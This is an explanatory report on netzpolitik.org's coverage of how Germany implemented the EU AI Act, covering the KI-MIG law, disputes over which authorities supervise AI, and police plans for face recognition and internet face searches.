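# netzpolitik.org's reporting on how Germany implements and enforces the EU AI Act

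## The news site and what the AI Act requires of Germany

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site on digital rights. Markus Beckedahl started it as a blog in 2002 and led it for twenty years; since August 2022 Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang have run the newsroom as joint editors-in-chief. The site covers state surveillance, data protection, open-source software and the regulation of the internet, and with these the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in German *KI-Verordnung*). Biselli, Chris Köver and Esther Menhard are among its authors on that subject. Germany needed a national law before its authorities could enforce the AI Act, and it got one in July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

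The publisher is a non-profit association in Berlin, netzpolitik.org e. V., which dates from 4 April 2013. Its statutes, the *Satzung netzpolitik.org e. V* (2024), give its purpose as public education and consumer protection, especially in data protection and digital consumer rights, and name reporting as a means to that end. Only natural persons can join, so companies and parties cannot vote. The members elect a three-person supervisory board, which appoints one chief editor and one manager to run the association. A chief editor may not sit on the board. If the association dissolves, its assets go to Digitale Gesellschaft e. V., a Berlin group that campaigns on digital rights.

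Donations pay for the work. Beckedahl told the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2016) that they covered four fifths of the budget, with advertising and job notices making up the rest. The site has since stopped carrying advertising. The appeal *Uns fehlen noch 477.000 Euro!* (2026) ("We are still 477,000 euros short") promises readers a site without ads, cookies or a paywall, and independent of the state, companies, parties and associations. By 5 December, when the podcast episode *Hey Leute, wir brauchen übrigens noch fast 500.000 Euro* (2026) came out, the gap had narrowed to 340,018 euros. The site reports its income and spending every quarter, most recently in *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026).

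Netzpolitik.org describes itself in *netzpolitik.org in English*: "We see ourselves as a journalistic website, but we are not neutral." It also declares a commitment to digital freedom rights and to putting them into political practice. According to the November appeal, its staff also appear as expert witnesses to warn against new surveillance powers. The site's tone is sharper when it asks for money. In *Die Hütte brennt! Wir gehen rein* ("The house is on fire! We're going in"), Leisegang (2026) accuses the federal government of building up the surveillance state and cutting back transparency. Readers can expect such a newsroom to look harder for gaps in the protection of fundamental rights than for costs to business, and should distinguish its verdicts from the documents it publishes.

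Those documents are useful even to people who reject the stance. Leisegang says the staff read bills of several hundred pages in the original, without relying on summaries, and publish the papers they obtain so that readers can judge for themselves. In February and April 2015, the site published internal papers on plans by the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence service, to expand its surveillance of social networks. On 31 July, the site announced that the federal prosecutor general, Harald Range, was investigating Beckedahl, his colleague Andre Meister and an unknown source for treason over the publication. Several thousand people demonstrated in support. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, forced Range into retirement on 4 August, and the prosecutors dropped the case the same month.

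### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies, authorities and citizens in every member state. National parliaments do not have to turn it into domestic law first, as they do with an EU directive, which sets an aim and leaves each state to write the rules. The German government's implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), puts the extra compliance cost for business and citizens at zero, on the grounds that all their duties already follow from the regulation.

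How strict those duties are depends on how an AI system is used. The strictest rules ban certain practices outright, including reading employees' emotions at work. For example, a call centre may not use software that infers its agents' moods from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or seven per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

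High-risk systems are legal only under certain conditions. A system can be high-risk because the AI Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications or grading exams, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must also ensure human oversight, among other duties. These requirements were to take effect in stages from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them.

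Transparency duties are lighter and affect more of daily life. A customer who writes to a company's chatbot must be able to tell that no human is answering. Peoplefone, a telephone provider, tells its business customers that voice systems must also make this clear at first contact, and that they must label deepfakes. New transparency requirements for certain systems and for AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, as the industry association Bitkom reminded its members in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

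A system's tier depends on how it is used, so the same software can move between tiers. If the call centre uses its emotion software on callers instead of employees, the ban no longer applies, but the system counts as high-risk and the company must inform the callers about it. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into none of the three tiers.

### What Germany had to add

The European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, and leaves nearly everything else to national authorities. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, a comment on the German draft law by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, lists what a member state must do. The state must have market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market or in use and can order corrections.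 It must also have notifying authorities, which assess, designate and supervise the bodies that test high-risk systems for conformity, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *The German AI Act Implementing Law*. And it must identify the authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can then demand the documentation that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

Member states had to publish a list of their fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024. By 2 August 2025, each had to set up or name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and make one market surveillance authority the single point of contact for the public and other member states. Each state can largely decide for itself how many authorities to name and whether to create a new one or extend an existing one, and Germany spent much of the following year arguing over that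 decision.

The resulting law is the KI-MIG (*KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*), the act on AI market surveillance and innovation promotion. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, the market surveillance authority wherever the act does not name another one. The agency already regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail. The financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for banks and insurers, and the existing product safety authorities remain responsible for their products. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a hybrid approach and argues that it lets companies keep their existing contacts.

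Much of the rest is procedure, which the AI Act could not set because it differs between legal systems. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must pass the complaint to the competent authority and tell the complainant which one that is. The German act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, also fills gaps in the schedule of fines. An organisation that skips a mandatory assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights faces a fine of up to 50,000 euros. An employer faces the same fine for failing to explain to a rejected applicant, when required, what part a high-risk system played in the decision. Once an authority has issued one of the AI Act's own, larger fines, the public prosecutor can drop the case only with that authority's agreement. The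 AI Act let each member state decide whether to fine its public bodies, and Germany chose to exempt them.

The KI-MIG extends the German whistleblower law to people who report violations of the AI Act. It also requires the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months and report the results to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. To promote AI development, the Bundesnetzagentur is to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies, especially smaller ones, can develop and test AI systems before selling them.

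### How the German law came about

Two ministries drafted the law, on either side of a federal election.

- **January 2025.** The economics ministry had charge of the matter in the government of Olaf Scholz. Press reports of a draft appeared on 13 January, according to a chronicle kept by the Universität des Saarlandes. A draft from the Bundeswirtschaftsministerium still carried a note in square brackets that budget figures for other bodies, among them BaFin and the federal states, were to follow.
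- **September 2025.** After the election of February 2025 the new government under Friedrich Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) and put Karsten Wildberger in charge of it. The draft from the BMDS (2025) bears the date 11 September. The bracketed note about missing budget figures was still in it.
- **October 2025.** The federal and state data protection authorities replied on 10 October with their *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), in which they objected to the ministry's choice of supervisor.
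- **11 February 2026.** The cabinet approved the bill. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) greeted the decision the same day with the remark that the law would settle whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy.
- **13 February and 9 March 2026.** The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and marked it as especially urgent. That label allowed it to go on to the Bundestag after three weeks without waiting for the Bundesrat's opinion, and it did so on 9 March.
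- **11 June 2026.** The Bundestag passed the law on the day that Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, had announced for the vote; ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) carried the news the next morning. In a resolution adopted alongside it, the Bundestag welcomed the aim of a framework friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy, and added that the AI Act needed capable and uniform market surveillance.
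- **10 July 2026.** The law passed the Bundesrat.
- **22 to 29 July 2026.** Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Merz and Wildberger signed the law on 22 July. It appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July and came into force the next day.

That was 361 days after the deadline for naming authorities. More than half of the delay came before the bill reached parliament. The deadline was 40 days past when the BMDS finished its September draft and 193 days past when the cabinet approved the bill. The Bundesrat, the Bundestag, the signatures and the printing took the remaining 168 days. The economics ministry had a draft more than six months before the deadline, so Germany did not start late. The election and the handover to a new ministry came between the two drafts and probably caused much of the delay, but they do not explain the five months between the September draft and the cabinet's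 decision.

The delay mattered most for the prohibited practices. They had been illegal since February 2025, and the AI Act's timetable left the first six months without national supervisors. Germany's delay added nearly twelve more months. During that time, a person who suspected an employer of using AI to read emotions in the office, for example, could not turn to any German authority with powers under the AI Act. Data protection authorities could still step in where the processing of personal data broke data protection law. The delay mattered little for high-risk systems because none of their requirements had taken effect yet. The Bundesnetzagentur announced its new powers on 29 July 2026, four days before most of the AI Act's remaining provisions began to apply.

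## Who supervises AI: the published draft law and the role of data protection authorities

By early September 2025, netzpolitik.org had published a draft of the implementing law that the BMDS was still revising. Other newsrooms also had the text. Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog* (2025), which carried a trade report of 28 August, covered the main decision, which was that the Bundesnetzagentur would both supervise the AI market and promote AI.

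The public argument began over a narrower provision, which covered high-risk systems in policing, border management, justice and elections. The ministry wanted these supervised by a new body inside the Bundesnetzagentur, the *Unabhängige KI-Marktüberwachungskammer* (UKIM), or independent AI market surveillance chamber. Data protection authorities had expected to do this themselves. On 31 July Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, had urged the government to name the supervisors that the AI Act envisaged. According to HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), these included the data protection authorities, at least for some areas.

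Germany's 17 state data protection authorities (Bavaria has two) protested on 4 September in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, spoke of "a massive weakening of fundamental rights". The authorities quoted one of the ministry's reasons, which was that it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation and that data protection authorities focus "primarily" on protecting fundamental rights. Kamp replied that her colleagues were to lose the role in a very sensitive area precisely because they protect those rights. The authorities added that they already have to weigh data protection against other rights, including the freedom of science and the freedom to run a business.

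heise online's *AI regulation* cited netzpolitik.org's copy of the draft when it reported the protest. It also noted that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, then the federal data protection commissioner, had not joined the state authorities, and that her office could not immediately explain why. The federal and state authorities issued the opinion of 10 October together, in response to the federal government's official draft, which still contained the UKIM.

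Before the BMDS existed, the government under Olaf Scholz already planned to give the Bundesnetzagentur most of the work, partly because it is a classic market surveillance authority, according to heise online. The economics and justice ministries wrote that government's draft, in which the Bundesregierung described the act as merely naming the competent authorities and regulating their cooperation. A press report from January 2025, listed in a chronicle by the Universität des Saarlandes, covered the areas where other authorities would supervise and the extra staff the Bundesnetzagentur would need. The change of government therefore left the basic design unchanged. Heise presented the chamber as the point where the BMDS went further than its predecessors.

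### How the act divides supervision

The Bundesnetzagentur is the default supervisor under the KI-MIG, so it oversees most of the uses that the AI Act brought under market surveillance for the first time, such as hiring software.

BaFin supervises AI in the financial sector, but only systems directly connected with a financial service. The act as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt lists the institutions for which BaFin is responsible, including the German branches of occupational pension funds based outside the EU. BaFin is also responsible for AI at the large banks that the European Central Bank ordinarily supervises, so these banks do not need to deal with the ECB about their AI.

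The bill also gave BaFin some say over technical standards. The Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security were to write joint cybersecurity guidelines for high-risk systems. Financial firms already follow DORA, a separate EU law on digital resilience, so BaFin was to write its own guidelines for them, in agreement with the Bundesnetzagentur and the authority responsible for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Technology's Legal Edge's *Germany's AI Implementation Act* (2026) explains that this preserves DORA's precedence.

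The bill also leaves supervision of AI in education and welfare to the 16 states, according to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a member briefing by KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association. The association objected, arguing that a company with one product for the whole country needs one coordinated contact, and asked for guidelines that bind every supervisor.

The drafts put a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, the KoKIVO (*Koordinierungs- und Kompetenzzentrum*), in charge of coordinating the many authorities involved. KI Bundesverband (2026) welcomed it as the first clear contact for companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, and expected it to improve advice, coordination and the handling of complaints.

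The UKIM, by contrast, would decide cases itself, through three members, and only for the sensitive uses. The bill that the cabinet sent to parliament in 2026 still included the UKIM. On 10 June, the Bundestag's digital committee recommended changes that included a joint federal and state committee on AI (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

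### Where a complaint goes

Suppose three organisations buy the same program, which infers emotions from voices. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reported that the Bundesnetzagentur is the central complaints body, where every complaint can start. How a complaint is handled after that depends on which organisation bought the program.

- **An employer** runs the program on its call-centre staff. The AI Act bans this, and no other authority has a special claim to the case, so the Bundesnetzagentur keeps it.
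- **A bank** runs the program on customers who phone to apply for a loan, and does not tell them. The use is directly connected with a financial service, so the Bundesnetzagentur must pass the complaint to BaFin. If the bank ran the program on its own staff, that connection would be missing and the case would stay with the Bundesnetzagentur. One bank can therefore have two AI supervisors for one piece of software.
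- **The Federal Police** run the program during interviews. Under the bill, the complaint would go to the UKIM. It would stay in the same building, so to speak, but three members with guaranteed independence would decide it. A complaint about the postponed requirements for high-risk systems could succeed only once they apply.

In all three cases a data protection authority may have to deal with the same program, because voices are personal data. Someone who complains about the Federal Police could also write to the federal data protection commissioner, who would apply different law to the same recordings and might reach a different result. This overlap is central to the dispute about the UKIM.

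### The dispute over Article 74(8)

Article 74(8) of the AI Act restricts whom a member state may choose as supervisor for the sensitive uses. It covers the listed high-risk systems in law enforcement, in migration, asylum and border control, and in the administration of justice and democratic processes. It also covers biometric systems when authorities use them for those purposes. For all of these, a member state must designate one of two kinds of authority:

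- the data protection authorities that are competent under the General Data Protection Regulation or under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice; or
- "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions laid down in" Articles 41 to 44 of that directive.

Kamp argued in September 2025 that European law had already settled the matter and left German lawmakers no choice. On the wording alone, this goes too far, since the article plainly allows another authority. According to heise online, the state authorities argued that the EU had included this second option only to accommodate national peculiarities in other countries, such as how they supervise data processing by police and courts. That may well be why the option was included, but the article does not limit it to particular countries, and a court would probably begin with the wording.

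Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, was also critical. At the Science Media Center's press briefing *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, he praised parts of the draft but pointed out that Article 74 assigns these sensitive areas to data protection authorities. In its comments to the BMDS, Hamburg acknowledged the option of another authority but still concluded that the UKIM breaches the article.

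The case against the UKIM is stronger if it rests on the directive's conditions for independence. Articles 41 to 44 require complete independence, and members may not take instructions from anyone. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body must appoint them in a transparent procedure for at least four years. Members can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority must choose its own staff, who answer to its members alone, and it must have a separate public budget. A free-standing commissioner's office can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a chamber inside a large federal agency has more trouble, particularly with the staff and the budget, because it would naturally share both with the agency.

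The EU Court of Justice has been strict with Germany about the independence of regulators before. In 2010 it ruled that the states had undermined the independence of their data protection authorities for the private sector by placing them under government oversight. It held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach EU law. In 2021 it ruled against Germany over the Bundesnetzagentur, because German law let the federal government settle questions about energy networks that EU law reserves for an independent regulator. Neither judgment settles whether the UKIM would be independent enough, since its members would have their own guarantees of independence. But if the chamber were independent only on paper, a legal challenge would probably succeed.

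### The government's reasons

The government gave practical reasons for passing over the data protection authorities. It did not want to split responsibility for the AI Act, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's analysis of why the draft left out the federal data protection commissioner. It also argued that these authorities have little experience with product regulation, which Hamburg disputed. The bill that the Bundestag received in March 2026 covers the alternatives in one sentence, which says that the government had examined several variants and preferred none of them.

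The point about experience has some force, because the AI Act takes its methods from product safety law, including conformity assessments, technical documentation and recalls. The Bundesnetzagentur already checks radio equipment in much the same way, while data protection authorities mostly examine how an organisation handles data. But the directive requires members of a supervisory authority to have the experience they need "in particular" in the protection of personal data, and Article 74(8) applies the same conditions to any substitute. A chamber of product safety experts would therefore be a poor fit for Article 74(8), the provision that permits it.

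Both proposals split responsibility. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, the data protection authorities appealed to the ministry's own stated aim of using existing structures and avoiding duplicate ones. They remain responsible for the same police systems under the directive whatever the KI-MIG provides, so the UKIM would be an additional supervisor and add to the bureaucracy. If the UKIM supervises a police system, the police have one authority for AI law and another for data protection law. If a data protection authority does both, the police have one supervisor, but at least two authorities supervise compliance with the AI Act. The government's solution is simpler for a company that sells to many kinds of customer, while the data protection authorities' solution is simpler for a police force and for a person who wants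 to complain about one.

In September 2025, the state authorities wrote that neither the Bundesnetzagentur nor the data protection authorities needed to hold all the powers, and that the AI Act already struck a balance between them.

### Industry and the March 2026 hearing

Business associations sided with the ministry, mostly because they wanted a single point of contact. Verena Pausder, who chairs the Startup Association, told heise online that Germany needed strong central supervision and "not a federal confusion of competencies". She called the data protection authorities' stance small-minded. *Fokus auf Pragmatismus und Innovation* (2025), from the employers' federation BDA, likewise endorsed the outline of the draft because employers need to know how they may use AI at work and whom to ask. The KI Bundesverband also backed the UKIM in principle.

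Both camps sent experts to the Bundestag's hearing on 23 March 2026. Kilian (2026) spoke for the KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 650 companies and experts. He wrote that many of its members have no legal department and little money for compliance, and that they needed clear requirements soon. For many of them, he wrote, the details of the German law would decide whether the AI Act held back innovation.

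Pia Sombetzki (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, wrote that the AI Act's stated purpose is to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, but that whether it achieves anything for fundamental rights depends on how well authorities enforce it. She welcomed a central contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur but objected to the UKIM's role. In an October comment, AlgorithmWatch (2025) had already called for independent oversight of the state's own AI and for a national register showing where and when the state uses AI. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise that register, so it did not distrust the agency as such.

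Almost everyone wanted a single contact point, but that does little to justify the UKIM, because the contact point does not have to be the authority that decides. The Bundesnetzagentur already forwards complaints about banks to BaFin, and it could forward complaints about the police to a data protection authority in the same way. Companies would still have one contact point. The better argument for keeping supervision of sensitive uses in the agency is that companies would otherwise lose a single interpretation of the rules. This argument carries less weight here than elsewhere, since most companies never sell software to the police or the courts.

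### The federal government and the states

Under the September draft, the Bundesnetzagentur would also have supervised AI in state authorities. The state data protection authorities called this unconstitutional, at least where a state authority performs a task that belongs to the states. German states run their own administrations and are largely responsible for policing and schools, so a federal agency would intrude on their powers if it ordered a state police force to switch off a program. Hamburg likewise insisted that the law respect the division of powers between the federation and the states.

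The states got part of what they wanted. They kept education and welfare in the cabinet's bill, and the committee's changes gave them a forum with the federal government. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reported that when the law reached the Bundesrat in July 2026, a call failed to send it to the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate over disputed bills. *KI-MIG*, a statement from the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the outcome and called for the authorities to build up capacity quickly.

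netzpolitik.org also covered a closely related conflict over who should supervise data protection in companies. Six days after the state authorities' protest about AI, Ingo Dachwitz's *Kommt der Kahlschlag?* ("Is the clear-cutting coming?", 2025) described the coalition's plan to concentrate this supervision "in the interest of business". Kamp and her colleagues from Hamburg and Hesse estimated that the state authorities handle about 70,000 cases a year outside the public sector. To take these on, the federal commissioner's office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Kamp told the site that several authorities are harder to pressure than one. Dachwitz also included the opposing view of Frederick Richter, head of the state-funded Stiftung Datenschutz, who described the state authorities as overloaded and their interpretations of the law as inconsistent.

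On 2 December 2026 the cabinet decided to centralise data protection supervision. netzpolitik.org published the key points of the plan the next day. In *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* ("Federal government wants to strip states of power over data protection"), Dachwitz (2026) called it the most radical option available. The plan comes from Alexander Dobrindt's interior ministry and would be part of a 2027 reform of the federal data protection act. Dachwitz reported that the coalition apparently does not intend to seek the Bundesrat's consent, although the Bundesrat has adopted different proposals. He warned that centralisation without enough staff would weaken supervision. The key points do not specify how many posts the federal commissioner would need, and they make the plan subject to funding.

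In *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026), the Bundesregierung promises more uniform law and less work for companies. The state data protection authorities reject the plan as legally unsound and expensive. In *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026), published by LfDI Baden-Württemberg, they say the Bundesrat's resolution and their own reform proposals offer a better approach.

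The plan would change which data protection authority works alongside the AI supervisors in commercial cases, but not who enforces the AI Act. The call-centre employee from the example could still complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about the emotion software, but would take a data protection complaint to the federal commissioner instead of the state one. State data protection authorities would still supervise state police forces, because the plan covers only commercial organisations. The overlap that those authorities criticised in the UKIM would therefore remain.

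## Police, migration and intelligence authorities: exemptions and face recognition

An intelligence service may be able to use face recognition without following the AI Act. The police need a special national law before they can use it live, and they must follow the rules for high-risk systems when they apply it to old footage. These cases are easy to confuse. For example, heise online's *Study* has a headline about live face recognition, but the article covers an expert opinion on searching for a suspect's face among pictures on the internet.

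### Exempt, banned or hidden from the public

Article 2(3) entirely exempts AI systems from the AI Act if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), by the Bundestag's research services, explains that this exemption is narrow. The EU Court of Justice understands national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and society against threats such as terrorism. This does not include ordinary policing or fighting serious crime. A program that the police use only to prevent terrorist attacks is exempt, but the AI Act applies if they also use it to find burglars.

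Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must provide for the exception, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. Germany may choose not to allow any of these uses. *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register by the digital policy association D64, calls for a ban on every form of remote biometric identification.

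Germany has moved the other way. In the summer of 2025, police began using live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station, and netzpolitik.org reported that Hesse was the first state to use it. A paper the Deutscher Bundestag printed in early 2026 cites that report and calls the step a dam breaking. On 10 July 2026, the Bundestag backed a new Federal Police Act, which, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), would let the Federal Police compare biometric data in real time. In the netzpolitik.org commentary *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, Schwarzbeck (2026) wrote that AI cameras at stations and the further tools planned have no place in a democracy. Both taz and Schwarzbeck reported the July vote as the decision, but Hausding (2026), in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, announced the final roll call for 25 September.

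The AI Act allows police to search stored footage with face recognition, but classifies this as a high-risk use. Article 26(10) requires approval from a judge or an administrative authority, unless the police are identifying a suspect for the first time. It bans searches with no link to a crime, and the police may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on a match.

These systems are also harder for outsiders to track. Providers of high-risk systems and the public authorities that use them must register the systems in an EU database. Under Article 49, this duty also applies to systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, but their entries contain less information and go into a non-public part that only the Commission and the supervisors described in Article 74(8) can read. A journalist could look up which hiring software is on the market but not which face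 recognition system a police force has registered.

Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, Article 26(10) is meant to prevent cases like one from Ulm. *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026) reports that a police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly also used face recognition to identify uninvolved people at a demonstration. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties litigation group, told netzpolitik.org that this was unlawful and that the police were investigating at random.

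### Plans to search the internet for faces

German police may currently compare a wanted person's photo only with police databases, mainly the national system INPOL. Two successive governments have wanted to let them compare it with pictures from the open internet.

Olaf Scholz's government was the first to try to give the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police these powers, in a security package that followed several terrorist attacks in 2024. They were to use an automated application to match faces and voices against publicly accessible personal data online. Schindler (2024), a legal scholar at the University of Kassel, set out the wording for the Bundestag and called the matching a considerable interference with fundamental rights. The bill with the police powers failed in the Bundesrat, and the coalition collapsed before it could try again.

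Friedrich Merz's government included the idea in its coalition agreement. Alexander Dobrindt's interior ministry finished two drafts on 26 June 2025. It split the plan in two so that only the second law would need the consent of the Bundesrat, where the earlier attempt had failed. On 23 July, netzpolitik.org published both drafts. When the Bundestag's research services examined the plan six months later, they cited the site's copies because the ministries were still negotiating.

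Civil society groups responded within weeks. In a press release from the Humanistische Union, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch said that Dobrindt was in effect proposing a "gigantic" face database that would include family photos and party selfies. Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) published an open letter making the same argument to Merz, Dobrindt, Vice-Chancellor Lars Klingbeil and Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig.

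In March 2026 Hubig presented her own draft, which amended the code of criminal procedure. heise online's *Digital dragnet* reported that it gave investigators internet face matching and AI-supported data analysis. Her draft covered prosecution, while Dobrindt's drafts covered the prevention of danger by the federal police forces. The two ministries had spent months coordinating, and by the spring of 2026 they agreed that the state should have the power to match faces against the internet.

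AlgorithmWatch (2026) lists who could use the search:

- The BKA and the Federal Police could use it to avert dangers.
- Criminal investigators could use it to establish facts, or to identify or locate an accused person or a witness.
- The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) could use it on foreigners without a valid passport, where it needs the match to establish their identity or nationality.

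The research services concluded that the national security exemption does not apply to a power that covers witnesses and asylum seekers, who are not suspected of anything. They reasoned that a power this broad is not exclusively about national security, so the AI Act applies to it.

The draft criminal procedure rule also sets a loose threshold for suspects. It requires an offence of considerable importance, "in particular" one from the list of offences for which telephone tapping is allowed. WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers in white-collar crime, objected that "in particular" makes the list only a set of examples and opens the rule to many other offences. It considered this too vague for a measure that typically affects many uninvolved people. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), in a statement hosted by netzpolitik.org, criticised another provision that would let the police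 pass data to private companies for training AI.

### Does the search need a database?

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a jeweller's shop, and the police have one clear picture of his face but no name. They search INPOL, the police database, and find no match. The bills would allow them to look for him on the internet.

Software would first convert the picture into a template, a set of measurements of the face. Comparing this template with one other picture is easy and needs no database. But the police do not know which picture to compare it with, so they need to compare it with as many as possible. AlgorithmWatch asked Dirk Lewandowski of the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences whether the police could do this without a stored collection. In *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, Lewandowski (2025) answered that they had no practical way to do so.

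This is because Google answers queries from an index it has built in advance by following links, downloading pages and processing them, rather than by searching the live web. A search that began only when the police uploaded the robber's picture would have to download every image it could reach, extract a template from each and compare it with the robber's. Google's image search already held more than ten billion pictures in 2010. At a thousand pictures a second, processing them would take almost four months, during which many would change or disappear. Lewandowski compares this to reading every book in a library from cover to cover to find one keyword, instead of using the indexes.

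He also argued that searching only selected sites would not help, because a single large platform has billions of images. The interfaces that some platforms offer to outside programs restrict access, and ordinary image search engines find pictures that look similar overall, not pictures of the same person. Deleting everything after each search would not help either, because he counts any systematic collection as a database, however briefly it exists.

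The Bundestag's research services put the question to three more experts, who agreed with him on all the main points. They added that a face search could store its information in the weights of a neural network or on another company's servers, but that this only moves the storage elsewhere. The research services' one reservation was that a detective may accept a slow, incomplete search that no search engine could offer its customers, especially if other clues narrow the field. For example, if the police know that a robber belongs to a particular sports club, they can feasibly check the club's website. But that is a much narrower task than searching the internet, and the research services did not ask any police practitioners.

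### Would the database be illegal?

The technical finding is solid, but the conclusion critics draw from it, that the plan breaks EU law, is less certain. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. Unlike the ban on live recognition, it has no exceptions for the police. But the Bundestag's research services found the critics' conclusion too sweeping, because the ban has several conditions.

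- **There must be a face recognition database.** The Commission's guidelines include temporary and decentralised ones. A mere folder of photographs is not enough, because the data must be suitable for biometric identification. The search for the robber would meet this condition.
- **The scraping must be untargeted.** The Commission compares this to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible. The robbery gives the police a reason to compare faces, but somebody must have collected the faces beforehand, with no such reason. The police could avoid the ban by building a new database for each case, limited to a defined group of people. The research services doubted that this would be practical.
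- **An AI system must do the work.** An ordinary crawler can download pictures without AI, and older algorithms can measure faces without it. The drafts mention AI in their explanatory parts but require only an "automated application".

The last condition is the most serious weakness in the critics' case, though it may give the police less room than it seems to. Photographs become a face recognition database only once software has extracted templates from them, and the accurate programs for this are neural networks. Without AI at this step, the police would probably get much worse search results. A court could still decide that the ban applies only if the scraping itself uses AI, in which case the police could avoid the ban by using a conventional crawler. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this. The ban also covers only faces, so it would not stop the police from matching the robber's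 voice.

If the police use AI and the ban does not apply, the search is high-risk. They would not need approval under Article 26(10) to identify the robber for the first time, but they could not arrest him just because the program found a match.

### The government's answer and the state of the bills

The Bundestag debated the whole package for half an hour at its first reading on 8 July 2026. In *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, Baack (2026) reported on the petition AlgorithmWatch handed over that day. Civil society groups complained that the bills did not explain how the search could work without breaking the AI Act, and that authorities could send biometric data to private firms abroad. The Left wanted to reject such systems outright, while the Greens wanted to allow the search under certain conditions. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens predicted that the government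 would end up before the Constitutional Court again.

Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, gave the clearest official answer on the AI Act at the interior committee's hearing on 21 September (Köver 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). She welcomed the bills' open wording on technology. She said that the AI Act forbids the police to collect and store the pictures themselves, but that under this wording they could use outside providers such as PimEyes, a face search engine. In the robbery case, the BKA would upload the picture to such a service and receive links to possible matches.

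Link concedes that the search needs a database. Köver objected that the providers' own collections violate the AI Act too, so the BKA would be relying on companies that break the rules it has to follow. This is a strong policy objection, and European data protection authorities already regard such companies' practices as unlawful. Whether the BKA would itself break Article 5(1)(e) is harder to say. The article bans using a prohibited system as well as selling it, so the answer depends partly on whether a police query counts as using the system that built the database.

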